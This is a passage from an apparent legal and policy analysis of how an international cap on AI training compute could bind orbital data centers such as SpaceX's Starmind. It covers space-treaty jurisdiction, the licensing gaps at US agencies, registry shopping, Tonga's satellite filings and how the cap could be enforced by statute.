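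Nationality covers the opposite case, in which a party's company uses a satellite on another state's register. It also makes the home state of the laboratory buying the compute responsible, along with the home state of the satellite company. The drafters would have to define which companies count as a party's. The place of incorporation is simple to check, but a company can easily choose where to incorporate. A test based on who controls the company is harder to evade, but governments would argue over complicated ownership.

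Launch is the broadest basis for applying a cap, because it covers a satellite with no other tie to any party, even after the satellite is sold. However, it would be unreasonable to blame a state that only hosted the launch for a run it had no legal power to stop. Launch should therefore serve as a basis mainly before liftoff. A party could agree to allow the launch of a satellite with more than 16 H100-equivalents only if it or another party will register the satellite or supervise its operator.

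The table shows which grounds would cover some typical satellites. In each row, the United States is a party to the cap and the other country is not.

| Satellite | Registry | Nationality | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company, launch and register | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American company, foreign launch and register | No | Yes | No |
| American satellite sold in orbit to a foreign company, still on the American register | Yes | No | Yes |
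| Foreign company and register, launched from Florida | No | No | Yes |
| Foreign company, launch and register, with an American laboratory as customer | No | Yes | No |
| Foreign company, launch, register and customer | No | No | No |

Together, the grounds cover every satellite except the last, but each alone would miss at least two of the first five. Using all of them means that several parties may be responsible for the same run, and each may wait for the others to act. The clause should therefore name one party to supervise each satellite, preferably the state of registry if it has joined the cap, and keep the others responsible if that party fails to do so.

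### States that have not joined

Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the general rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the state expressly accepts it in writing. A compute cap therefore could not bind a state that refused it, however many others signed.

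The Outer Space Treaty would not bind a state to a compute cap it has not joined. Such a state may well be a party to the Outer Space Treaty, and Article III then obliges it to follow international law in space. But this obligation covers only the law that binds the state, which does not include the cap.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty still requires a state that has not joined the compute cap to authorize and supervise its companies' activities in space, so it cannot tell other governments that an orbital data center is a private matter. But it only has to make sure the company follows that treaty's rules, which do not limit computing. A government that knew about a run of 10^27 FLOP, watched it closely and let it finish would have met this duty.

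Supervision still has some value for the parties to the cap. A government that has to supervise an orbital data center should know who operates it and what it is for, and other governments can ask for that information. If the supervising government later decided to join the cap, it would only need to change its own licensing rules to enforce a limit.

A few routes could extend the cap without an ordinary signature:

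Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI, which would be especially useful because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

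Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law. For that to happen, states must widely follow the rule and believe the law requires them to. A number such as 10^24 FLOP is unlikely to become customary law, partly because the draft's agency could change it. A general duty to prevent very dangerous training runs might have a better chance, but it would take years to become custom, and a state that had objected throughout could claim an exemption.

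**The UN Security Council.** The Council can bind all UN members, whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, it imposed sanctions even though the country had announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the Council ordered all states to limit training, Article III's reference to the UN Charter would remove any doubt that the order applied in space. All five permanent members would have to support the order or abstain, but any cap would already need the agreement of two of them, the United States and China.

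### An American satellite under a US-China cap

Suppose the draft by Scher and colleagues, with its limit of 10^24 FLOP, is in force between the United States and China. A Starmind satellite launches from Florida, and the United States registers it. The company behind it is American under any test of nationality. The FCC accepted the application from Space Exploration Holdings, LLC, and SpaceX gave an address in Hawthorne, California, in its filings. SpaceX then trains a new model on the satellite. If the satellite's rack matches the FP16 speed of its ground version, the run passes the limit after 40 days.

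Congress would first have to pass a law prohibiting such runs, because an agreement like this one would not by itself let an American court punish SpaceX. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 applied that treaty to American companies, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. The 1998 act passed about a year and a half after the United States ratified the chemical weapons treaty in April 1997. In that time, one Starmind satellite could finish more than a dozen runs of 10^24 FLOP.

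If Congress passed no law, the United States would be breaking the draft's duty to "ban and prohibit" large runs even before SpaceX had trained anything. The lack of a statute would not excuse the breach, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its own law to justify breaking a treaty.

Suppose that Congress did pass the law, and SpaceX broke it by deceiving its regulator. On Cheng's reading of Article VI, the United States would have broken its promise not to "conduct" such runs. On Schmeichel's reading, China would have to rely on the promise not to "permit" them, and it is not clear that a deceived government has permitted anything. China could point to the stricter verb "prevents" in Article I of the draft, although lawyers would disagree about whether it requires success or only serious effort.

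This dispute matters less because the draft also requires a party that discovers a run above the thresholds to report it to the Coalition Technical Body and halt it. If the United States discovered such a run and let it continue, it would be in breach on either reading.

In this case, the space treaties add little, except that Article VI may affect who conducted the run. The draft already covers SpaceX as an entity within American jurisdiction, as it would if the chips were in Texas. The register matters if SpaceX rents the satellite to a laboratory in a country that has not joined. The laboratory is not clearly within American jurisdiction, and SpaceX did not conduct the run. But the run took place on a satellite over which Article VIII gives the United States jurisdiction, so Article I of the draft obliges the United States to prevent it. Article I concerns superintelligence, and the laboratory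 may deny that it was trying to build that, but the draft presumes that unauthorized development above its limits has that aim.

The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese company with a satellite on China's register, because China is a party to both space treaties. For both countries, the rule on hardware would cause trouble sooner than the limit on training. Read literally, Article V would put the United States in breach once the 120 days had passed if any Starmind satellite were still in orbit with its chips on board. If the agency instead agreed to treat satellites as declared facilities, the United States would have to list each one and update the list every 90 days. The agency would also have to approve chip transfers for nearly 700 satellites a day at the pace SpaceX would need in the last two years before its 2040 deadline.

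## Can national space licences impose a compute limit?

A compute cap would bind a company such as SpaceX only through a statute or licence from its own government, and Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty leaves each government to decide how to supervise its companies in space. The United States licenses launches and radio signals, but no US agency has clear power over what a satellite computes in orbit, whereas British law gives its regulator more discretion.

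### What the Starmind licence covers

The FCC's power over satellites comes from the Communications Act of 1934, which forbids anyone to transmit by radio within American jurisdiction without a licence. The agency must find that a licence would serve the public interest before granting it.

Starmind will use very little radio, because its satellites will communicate mainly by laser. According to Trading Center's *SpaceX, via libera FCC a 1 milione di satelliti per data center* (2026), the FCC authorized only backup and emergency radio links for telemetry, tracking and command, which let SpaceX monitor and steer a satellite when the main link fails. TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'* therefore warns that the decision is not full approval for orbital data centers. But SpaceX does not need a separate American permit for the computing, because no agency issues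 one.

*Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, describes the radio conditions. SpaceX may not cause interference or demand protection from it. If another operator sends evidence of interference, SpaceX must stop transmitting until it fixes the problem. SpaceX also needs a licence for each ground station before Starmind satellites connect to that station.

Other conditions concern collisions and debris. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for satellites below 600 kilometers, but SpaceX must file a final plan before it deploys any above that height. The agency postponed a decision on whether some satellites may retire to other orbits instead of burning up in the atmosphere.

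Supervision continues after launch. Trading Center reports that SpaceX must tell the FCC every six months about close approaches, maneuvers, retired satellites, re-entries, new deployments and its use of radio frequencies. Nothing on this list concerns computing. Even if the reports covered computing, one Starmind satellite could finish four training runs of 10^24 FLOP between two reports, at 40 days a run.

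The licence lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working, so it could easily outlast negotiations over a cap. The Communications Act lets the FCC modify a licence during its term if the public interest requires it. A licence from 2026 would not exempt SpaceX from a later law.

### Could the FCC have limited the computing?

The FCC said it dismissed objections on topics outside its authority, such as environmental concerns, according to KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). It responded to astronomers' worries about bright satellites only by accepting SpaceX's commitment to coordinate with the National Science Foundation. The American Astronomical Society complained that the licence does not formally require this coordination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste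 Taxpayer Dollars* (2026).

The FCC had taken the same position in July on a test satellite from Reflect Orbital, a California startup that wants to shine sunlight onto the ground at night with an 18-meter mirror. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) licensed the satellite's radio links and concluded that the objections justified neither a refusal nor extra conditions. The agency ruled that light pollution, interference with telescopes and the safety risks astronomers had raised were outside its authority, according to Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space* (2026). In October it also excluded the effects on optical astronomy from its review of 15,000 SpaceX phone satellites, as The Vanguard USA's *FCC clears SpaceX for 15,000 direct-to-phone satellites* (2026) reported.

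A petition to limit training on Starmind would probably have failed for the same reason. If a mirror's glare has too little to do with radio for the FCC to regulate it, the computation inside a chip has even less to do with radio.

There is also a case that the FCC can consider the dangers of AI when it licenses satellites. Báo Mới reports that the FCC found the licence to be in the public interest partly because it would strengthen America's position in AI. If the agency can weigh AI's benefits, it can arguably weigh its dangers too. The FCC has also had rules on orbital debris since 2004, although the Communications Act does not mention debris. The environmental law group Earthjustice argues that the law requires the agency to consider all the risks of such proposals (Conley, 2026, *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval*).

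American courts would probably reject a compute limit based on this argument. In a 1976 case about the Federal Power Commission, the Supreme Court held that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from the statute's purposes and does not authorize an agency to promote the general welfare. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Even the FCC's role in space safety is under challenge. *Space-based Data Centers*, published on the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade association's policy blog, mentions a letter on the subject from the leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee.

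A compute limit would be more likely to survive a court challenge if the operator accepted it voluntarily. Reflect Orbital's licence requires the company to keep the commitments in its application, and the FCC has enforced such commitments before. In 2023 Dish Network paid $150,000 for leaving a retired satellite far below the disposal orbit it had promised. If SpaceX promised in an application not to train above a certain limit, the FCC might be able to hold it to that. But a company that intended to break a cap would either not make the promise or make it dishonestly.

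### A satellite without radio

By international convention, radio waves are those below 3,000 gigahertz. Communication lasers operate at around 200,000 gigahertz, so a satellite that used only lasers would need no FCC licence. Its operator would also avoid the debris plan and half-yearly reports that the licence requires. Article VI would still oblige the United States to supervise the satellite, but no agency would be responsible for doing so.

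Few operators would rely on laser links alone today, because a satellite without a backup is lost if its laser link fails. Starmind's data would also travel to the ground over Starlink, which has its own FCC radio licences. An operator with its own laser ground stations could avoid radio altogether, though it would need several because clouds block the beam.

Defense Department satellites are another gap because the FCC does not license them (Breaking Defense, 2026), although commercial operators that sell services to the military do need a licence. If Congress enforced a cap only through the FCC, it would not cover a military data center in orbit.

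### The launch review and the gap after it

A rocket company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch from the United States, and the FAA reviews what the rocket carries. It checks that the payload's owner has every other permit it needs, and that the launch would not endanger public safety, national security, foreign policy interests or the country's international obligations. The FAA does not review what the Federal Communications Commission or the Commerce Department already regulates. Since neither agency regulates what a satellite computes, computing falls within the FAA's review.

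If the United States joined an international compute cap, the FAA's payload review could help enforce it, because the cap would then be one of the country's international obligations. The FAA asks applicants what the payload will do during its life, and could refuse to let a satellite launch if it was meant to carry out a training run above the limit. It could also require the operator to have a compute licence, if Congress had created one.

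The weakness of the FAA's payload review is that it happens only once. Putting chips in orbit does not break a cap on training, so the FAA would have to rely on the operator's stated plans. It can also approve a whole class of payloads together, which would suit a constellation of identical satellites. The FAA has no power over a satellite after it separates from the rocket.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) licenses private satellites that observe the Earth. Mack's *Roadside Service in the Final Frontier* explains that no American agency has statutory authority over what a spacecraft does in orbit outside the mandates of these three agencies. The paper covers companies that inspect and repair other companies' satellites, but orbital data centers are in the same position. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) argues that the agencies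 also coordinate too little to test space companies' claims.

In Executive Order 14335 of August 2025, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to propose an authorization process for space activities that existing law does not cover. In March 2026 the department's Office of Space Commerce proposed a "Space Commerce Certification". According to Mack, a company could apply for a single certificate, with a presumption of approval and a decision by a fixed deadline. In return it would make "light-touch" commitments on the national interest.

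Mack, writing after March, treats the certification as a proposal the government has not yet adopted. Congress has been trying to pass a law on the subject for nearly a decade, according to a legal analysis republished by LexBlog.

The certificate could include a commitment to a compute limit, but it would be voluntary, so a company that did not want a limit could do without it. Because approval is presumed, the government would also need a reason to refuse a certificate, which is difficult to find when no American law limits training. Certification might help the United States better explain how it authorizes new activities under Article VI, but it would do little to supervise a company that did not apply.

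The FCC is also moving toward faster approval. In July it replaced its licensing process with what it calls a "licensing assembly line", according to an FCC summary. A proposal from March, titled *Spectrum Abundance for Weird Space Stuff*, would find radio frequencies for new kinds of missions. Neither would have the FCC examine the mission itself.

### Swarm: a launch after a refusal

Swarm Technologies, a California startup, has already launched satellites that its American regulator had refused to license. In December 2017 the FCC rejected its application to test four satellites for a messaging network. They were smaller than a paperback, and the military's tracking network might lose sight of them. Swarm launched them anyway on 12 January 2018, on an Indian government rocket.

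Swarm settled with the FCC in December 2018. It admitted the violation, paid $900,000, accepted a five-year compliance plan and agreed to report its launches to the agency in advance for three years. The FCC had also found that the company ran unauthorized radio tests on the ground. Less than a year after the settlement, the agency licensed Swarm to fly 150 satellites. SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

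Swarm remained subject to American law despite launching from India, because it was an American company that used radio. It needed the FCC's goodwill to get more licences and stay in business, so it had strong reasons to settle.

In other respects, the case is discouraging for a compute cap. The refusal did not stop the launch, and the FAA never reviewed the payload because a foreign government carried it. The penalty came eleven months after the launch, enough time for a Starmind satellite to finish eight runs of 10^24 FLOP, and was about a tenth of the cost of launching one such satellite and equipping it with chips. Most important, Swarm's offense concerned radio, so the FCC would have had no grounds to refuse or punish an orbital data center that used only lasers.

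### Foreign satellites with American customers

The FCC has a separate power over satellites that other countries license, because their operators need its permission, known as market access, to exchange radio signals with ground stations in the United States. In April 2026, the FCC dismissed several companies' requests for certain satellite frequencies, including a bid for market access by the Spanish startup Sateliot, according to ISS Tracker's *FCC throws out satellite spectrum challenges as D2D dealmaking heats up*. That decision was about who may use scarce frequencies, so it does not show that the FCC could exclude a satellite because of what the satellite computes.

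The FCC nevertheless has a stronger legal basis for imposing such a condition on a foreign satellite seeking market access than on an American one. When it considers market access, it looks at national security, law enforcement, foreign policy and trade, and it usually defers to the rest of the government on these subjects. It often makes a foreign-owned company's licence conditional on the company keeping its promises to the security agencies. If the United States had joined a cap, the State Department could ask the FCC to admit only foreign data centers whose operators agreed to respect the limit and open their logs.

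This power covers only the radio link. A foreign operator could send its data to a ground station in Canada and sell computing to American customers over the internet without using any American spectrum. It could also transfer the data by laser to another company's network that already had access. Congress would have to regulate the purchase of computing, however the data travels, to close these routes.

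### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain requires a licence for space activities whether or not they use radio, so a satellite that communicates only by laser still needs one. The Outer Space Act 1986 forbids British nationals and companies from launching or operating a space object, or carrying on any other activity in outer space, without a licence. It now applies to what they do from abroad, while the Space Industry Act 2018 covers activities carried out from the United Kingdom.

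The 1986 act lets the government attach whatever conditions it thinks fit to a licence. Its examples include inspections of the company's facilities and equipment, information about the nature and results of its activities, and a duty to avoid breaching Britain's international obligations. If a company breaks a condition, the government can order it to stop the activity or dispose of the satellite, and can go to court to enforce the order.

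A British regulator could probably write a compute limit into a licence without a new statute if Britain had joined an international cap. Until then, it would have to justify the limit on grounds of safety or national security, and a company could challenge it as outside the act's purpose. Mack describes an exercise in 2024 and 2025 in which three satellite-servicing companies worked through a simulated licence application with British regulators, which produced more than 60 recommendations. A similar exercise for a compute limit could establish which logs an orbital data center can hand over.

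The European Union's Space Act is less useful. The European Commission proposed it in June 2025, and it was still a draft in July 2026. It would set common rules on collision avoidance, debris, cybersecurity and environmental impact, including for foreign operators that sell space services in the EU. Supervision would continue after launch, but only on these subjects, so a regulator could not use it to limit training. Member states would have to rely on their own space laws, some of which already cover activities in orbit. Mack names France as an example.

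The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission and take extra safety measures. These duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model, including in orbit. The act sets no upper limit on training compute, and it does not apply if the developer keeps the model off the EU market. It shows that a legislature can regulate the computation behind a model without deciding where a satellite is.

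**China** has long regulated private satellites through administrative measures rather than a general space statute. Under interim measures from 2002, a company needs a licence for a civilian launch project, including the launch abroad of a satellite that a Chinese company owns. The project must not endanger national security or violate China's treaty commitments, so the licensing authority could refuse a data center whose operator planned to break a compute cap that China had accepted by treaty. The licence covers the launch and includes little about what the satellite does in later years. The government has other ways to influence operators, since much of the Chinese space industry belongs to the state or depends on it. How strictly China would supervise computing in orbit therefore depends more on political will than on the text of the licence, and other governments would find the supervision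 hard to verify.

| Regulator | What needs a permit | Compute condition under present powers | Supervision in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, FCC | Radio use | Doubtful without the operator's consent | Reports on radio, debris and maneuvers |
| US, FAA | Launch | Possible before launch, if the US joins a cap | None |
| US, Commerce (proposed) | Nothing, since the certificate is voluntary | Only for companies that apply | Only for companies that apply |
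| Britain | Any activity in space | Probably, if Britain joins a cap | Inspections, reports and orders to stop |
| EU Space Act (proposed) | Space services in the EU | No | Safety, cybersecurity and environment |
| China | Launch projects | Possible before launch, if China joins a cap | Little in the licence itself |

### What a statute would need

Congress has a better model than the radio licence in its law on satellites that observe the Earth. No person "subject to the jurisdiction or control of the United States" may operate a private remote-sensing system, directly or through a subsidiary or affiliate, without a licence from NOAA. The duty attaches to the company and its activity, so it applies however the satellite communicates and whoever launched it. NOAA can issue subpoenas and can ask a court to suspend a licence and stop operations immediately.

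A compute statute could use nearly the same words:

*No person subject to the jurisdiction or control of the United States may, directly or through a subsidiary or affiliate, operate a space object with more than 16 H100-equivalents, or use one to train an AI model, without a licence.*

The statute would then have to prohibit training runs above the cap, because a licensing rule alone would let the regulator approve such runs. It should count the whole run, including computation done on the ground or on other satellites. Congress should also state that the statute applies in orbit, as it did for patents in 1990.

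The Disruptive Competition Project recommends that Congress require space operators to follow the same rules as companies on the ground where applicable, and let regulators make exceptions for rules that are impractical to enforce in space. This is sensible for most rules, but exceptions to a compute cap would be dangerous because physical inspection is an obvious requirement to waive. An operator excused from inspections should have to accept a substitute, such as chip counts before launch and tamper-proof logs afterwards.

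The same article asks Congress to give a single regulator authority over new space activities. For a compute cap, that regulator would need the power to

- demand logs and customer records at any time, since a run can be over in weeks;
- order the operator to switch off the chips;
- lower the limit when the international agreement lowers it.

After *Loper Bright*, Congress would have to grant the last of these powers expressly. It should also bar the FAA from approving the launch of a large computing payload that has no compute licence. The FAA would not review payloads launched abroad, so for those the law would have to rely on the owner's duty.

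The penalties in the remote-sensing law are too small to enforce a compute limit. The maximum is $10,000 a day before adjustment for inflation, or $400,000 for a 40-day training run. A company that expected to sell the resulting model would treat that as a cost of business. Fines should therefore depend on the value of the model, and a court should be able to order the company to delete the weights.

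Finally, the statute would have to cover the government's own satellites. A cap binds the state itself, so a training run above it on a Defense Department satellite would be a breach by the United States on any reading of Article VI. The military does not need the FCC's permission and might not accept inspection by a civilian agency, so Congress might have to assign these inspections to someone with security clearance.

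## Can an operator escape a cap by choosing another state?

A company that finds its own country's licence too strict can look for an easier one in another country. Shipowners have long registered ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia for this reason, and some lawyers expect satellite operators to do the same. Muhammad Rabeet Ali of the University of London calls this danger "orbital regulatory arbitrage" in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres*, 2026). He fears that an operator's choice of register, rather than the location of its users, will determine which law governs the world's data.

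Choosing a state for its lenient rules is called registry shopping. To escape a compute cap this way, an operator would need a lenient state that had not joined the cap and a launch that gave no party to the cap a say over the satellite. The state is probably easier to find than the launch, judging by Tonga, which leased out orbital slots, though not registration, in the 1990s.

### Tonga's sixteen positions

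A satellite orbiting about 36,000 kilometers above the equator circles at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it stays above one place and a fixed dish can stay pointed at it. Satellites in this geostationary orbit that use the same frequencies and serve the same area usually have to be two degrees apart, which leaves about 180 positions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio, keeps the record of who may use them. Only a government can make an ITU filing, which requests recognized use of frequencies and an orbit, and earlier filings have priority over later ones. Around 1990, filing was free, and a government did not have to show that it could pay for a satellite.

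Mats Nilson, an American businessman, saw an opportunity in these rules. He had been chief strategic planner at Intelsat, the intergovernmental organization that then dominated international satellite communication, and had noticed that it was claiming too few positions over Asia and the Pacific. Anthony van Fossen's *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (1999) gives the fullest account of what followed. Nilson began lobbying the king of Tonga in 1987. According to a Tongan presentation on the ITU's website, the government approved a company, Tongasat, in 1988. The company was registered in February 1989, and on 23 March 1990 Tonga claimed 16 positions, almost 9% of the total.

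Nilson expected to lease each position for about $2 million a year. Five Intelsat members protested that Tonga wanted to hoard positions and lease them for profit, and in August 1990 Intelsat asked the ITU to change its rules. In June 1991 Tonga settled for six positions and gave up its other claims. Van Fossen writes that Tonga soon added three more, and that its nine positions made it the sixth-largest claimant in the world. The Los Angeles Times' *Elbowing for a Piece of Space* (1993) counted only seven, so the last two may have come later.

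Nilson told the newspaper that two American companies, Rimsat and Unicom, were paying less than $2 million a year for each of five positions. According to van Fossen, Rimsat's contract for its first two positions required $1.2 million in advance, $1.5 million for each satellite and $100,000 a month. Little of the money reached the public. Tongasat, which was 60% owned by the king's daughter, paid the Tonga Trust Fund about $1.1 million in total for 1994 and 1995.

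One later deal was much larger. China put a satellite at one of Tonga's positions in 2006 and, after a legal dispute, agreed to pay just under $50 million, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *“Tongasat” Scandal Escalates* (2018). Tongans then went to court over who was entitled to the money. Matangi Tonga reported that the judge noted the rights to the position belonged to the kingdom, not to its agent, Tongasat.

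Tonga could not by itself keep other countries out of its orbital positions. In July 1992 a private Indonesian company moved an old satellite to 134 degrees East, which the ITU had accepted as Tonga's. Tonga threatened to jam Indonesian links, and in August 1993 Rimsat moved a used Russian satellite into the same position. The Los Angeles Times reported that the ITU conceded it had no way to enforce its treaty.

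The two governments agreed in late 1993 to share the position but disagreed about how long the agreement would last. In 1996 Tonga complained that a transmitter on Sumatra was jamming its signals, and talks in Sydney broke down the following February. After more proceedings in Geneva, the two sides adjusted their satellites so that both could operate there.

### What Tonga sold

Van Fossen describes Tongasat as offering "a flag of convenience for satellites". This fits the business, because a small state with low fees was letting foreigners profit from its sovereignty, but it is misleading about the law. Tonga sold priority in the use of frequencies at a position in orbit. It did not own the positions, as *Competitive satellite placement and the economic geography of the geostationary orbit* (2026) points out.

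The ITU's frequency register is separate from the national registers of space objects mentioned in Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, so a satellite can use one state's filing while on another state's register. The Hong Kong satellite Apstar 1 moved to a Tongan position in 1994 after complaints of interference, and its owners began to pay Tonga. But Britain, which then governed Hong Kong, had the satellite on its register, so Tonga gained no jurisdiction over it.

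Tonga had no practical control over the satellites either. Rimsat's were Russian, and a Russian ground station operated them. In September 1995, when Rimsat was behind on its payments, the Russians took over its two remaining satellites and told its customers to deal with Moscow or lose their service. An American federal court had ruled against the takeover, but the Russians replied that no American court had jurisdiction over them. Rimsat was an Indiana business incorporated on the Caribbean island of Nevis, and courts in both places were handling its bankruptcy. Neither the courts nor Tonga got the satellites back. A government that tried to stop an unlawful training run could have the same problem if somebody beyond its courts' reach controlled the satellite.

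Tonga still files for satellite networks on behalf of foreign operators. According to de Selding's *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home*, SpaceX filed through Tonga in October 2023, apparently for the first time, for a network of 29,988 satellites. The filing did not make SpaceX a Tongan company, and it does not affect which states will be the satellites' launching states.

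Tonga's case therefore shows that a small state will rent out a legal status when doing so places little burden on it. It does not show that states would also sell registration. An ITU filing creates no liability for damage a satellite causes, but only a launching state can register a satellite, and launching states are liable for that damage.

Tonga's imitators are better evidence that operators will change governments to get easier rules. GE Americom, which controlled more orbital positions over the United States than any other company, abandoned the FCC's process and asked Gibraltar to obtain 12 international positions for it. Orion Asia Pacific went to the Marshall Islands, partly to avoid American limits on foreign ownership. Mauritius and Singapore filed for large numbers of positions, apparently to offer them to foreign companies. Van Fossen, who reports these cases, notes that most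 of these places were tax havens, already experienced in renting out their sovereignty.

### Paper satellites

Satellites that exist only in ITU filings are known as paper satellites. ITU members have tried several times to discourage them since Tonga's claim:

- Filings expire. Under rules that Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) describes, a government had nine years at most to start using the frequencies, or seven if it filed after November 1997. Tongasat bought an old satellite and moved it to 70 degrees East, which skeptics took for an attempt to keep the position.
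- Since 1997, governments have had to tell the ITU who is building and launching a satellite. But they can wait until 30 days after the deadline for starting to use the frequencies, according to an ITU resolution, and the rule does not cover all frequency bands.
- The ITU also began in 1997 to charge for the cost of processing filings. Members rejected higher fees meant to deter speculation.
- Until 2019, a government did not have to confirm that it had launched a whole constellation in order to keep its rights, as ITU's *Resolution 35 (WRC-19)* (2019) records. In some bands, an operator now has to launch 10% of the satellites within two years after the seven-year period ends, half within five years and all within seven. If it falls short, it keeps rights only in proportion to what it has launched, according to SpaceNews.

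The 2019 rules did not stop the filings. In September 2021 Rwanda filed for a constellation of more than 300,000 satellites. *One million (paper) satellites* (Falle, Wright and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) gives the figure as 337,320, while Space Intel Report gives 327,320. Space Intel Report also wrote that the heads of the African Union's and South Africa's space agencies were as surprised as everyone else. Rwanda was working with E-Space, a company registered in France and founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. Nine months after the filing, Rwanda still wanted to go ahead, according to Advanced Television's *Rwanda still wants 300,000+ satellites* (2022). In June 2023 France filed for 116,640 satellites for the same company, which left it unclear how many E-Space really planned.

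Falle and colleagues counted the filings in the ITU's database for constellations of ten or more satellites. Between 2017 and 2022, governments filed for more than 300 constellations with over a million satellites in total, more than 115 times the number then operating. They filed for over 900,000 of these satellites after the 2019 reform. China and the United States filed for the most constellations, but Rwanda and Solomon Islands were among the states that filed for more than 10,000 satellites at once.

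Several companies had more than one government file for them. Norway, Germany and the United States all filed for SpaceX, and Britain, France and Mexico for OneWeb. Papua New Guinea filed for the American company Omnispace. Falle and colleagues think that companies probably compare governments' fees, scrutiny and openness before choosing, which could lead to flags of convenience. They do not accuse the smaller states of bad faith, since a filing also gives a poor country a way into a growing industry.

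The ITU could be a model for a compute cap. Its 193 members can change their radio rules at a conference, usually by consensus, without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty each time. The next conference is in Shanghai in 2027, according to the ITU's *Non-geostationary satellite systems*. A cap whose limit has to fall as algorithms improve would need a similar procedure.

ITU filings are less useful for finding out about orbital data centers. They often appear years before a launch, but governments report frequencies, orbits, manufacturers and launches, not chips. An operator that used only lasers would have no radio frequencies to file for. And with filings for a million satellites, an inspector could not tell from them which projects were serious.

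### Flags of convenience at sea and in orbit

A ship flies a flag of convenience when its owner pays to register it in a country where the owner is not really based, in return for lower taxes and looser rules. Falle and colleagues note that these ships have poor safety records, which is unsurprising because their flag states do little to regulate them or enforce the rules.

States have tried to limit the practice at sea. Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) repeats a 1958 rule requiring a "genuine link" between a ship and the state whose flag it flies, but it doesn't define the link or set a penalty for lacking one. In the *Saiga* tanker case in 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the rule is meant to make flag states fulfil their duties, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a ship's registration. A 1986 UN convention would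 have defined the link more closely, through ownership, crew and management, but too few states joined for it to take effect.

Port inspections have worked better, because every ship must eventually enter a port, where the local government can detain it if it is unsafe. A satellite never comes to port, but its operator needs ground stations and customers. *Competitive satellite placement and the economic geography of the geostationary orbit* cites recent proposals to use access to these in the same way.

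Registry shopping is harder in space than at sea. Any state may register a ship, and an owner in trouble with one flag state can move to another. A satellite's owner can choose only among its launching states, usually two or three, and no state can become a launching state after the launch. Registration also exposes the state to more risk. If a Panamanian tanker spills its oil, the victims normally claim from the shipowner and its insurers, not from Panama. A launching state itself owes compensation for damage its satellite causes, even after the satellite is sold. A small state that registered thousands of satellites could have to pay for damage whenever one came down, unless it made the operators insure it against such claims.

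But a lenient state can also qualify as a launching state by procuring a launch, even if it has no rocket, launch site or engineers. Its government could buy a launch and hand the satellite to a company, or pass a law declaring that it procures every launch its companies buy. The Registration Convention doesn't require a genuine link between the state of registry and the operator, so the state doesn't have to be the operator's home or employ anyone who could tell a training run from ordinary use.

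Ali wants a genuine-link requirement for registering satellites. The Disruptive Competition Project warns that orbital data centers may fly flags of convenience, and asks Congress to prevent this. A genuine-link rule copied from maritime law would probably fail in space for the same reasons it has failed at sea, and it would not bind states that rejected it.

When a satellite has more than one launching state, those states must decide jointly which of them registers it. The parties to a cap could make more use of this rule by promising each other that, when one of them shares a launch with an outside state, it will accept that state as the state of registry only if the outside state agrees to apply the cap on board. An outside state could then avoid the condition only by finding a launch that involved no party to the cap.

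### Moving a satellite to another state after launch

A company that launched under strict rules might later try to move its satellite to a lenient state. Selling the satellite in orbit changes its owner, and usually the state that supervises its operator, but not its launching states. A buyer's home state that took no part in the launch therefore cannot become the state of registry.

The Netherlands faced this problem in 1998, when Intelsat transferred five satellites in orbit to a new Dutch company, New Skies. The satellites had been launched from Florida and French Guiana without Dutch involvement. The Dutch government later told the UN that it was neither a launching state nor the state of registry. It accepted responsibility for the satellites' operation under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty and claimed jurisdiction and control over them under Article VIII.

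The Netherlands' acceptance of responsibility was consistent with the Outer Space Treaty, since New Skies was a Dutch company. Its claim to jurisdiction is harder to defend, because Article VIII gives jurisdiction to the state that registered the satellite. This mattered little in practice, probably because no other state wanted to control a few television and telephone satellites. It would matter a great deal if one government wanted to stop a training run in orbit and another wanted to protect it.

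Resolution 62/101, the UN General Assembly's advice on registering satellites, also recommends a procedure for such sales. The state of registry and the state that now supervises the satellite should together tell the UN when supervision changed, who the new owner or operator is, and whether the satellite's position or function has changed. If no state registered the satellite, the supervising state should send this information itself. Other governments would then know whom to ask about the satellite, but the resolution does not move it to a new register.

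Registration can move between launching states. When Hong Kong returned to China in July 1997, Britain took Apstar 1 and three other Hong Kong satellites off its register and China entered them in its own. China qualified as a launching state because Chinese rockets had launched them. An operator could have a strict state and a lenient one jointly procure the launch, then ask to move the registration to the lenient state, but the strict state would have to agree.

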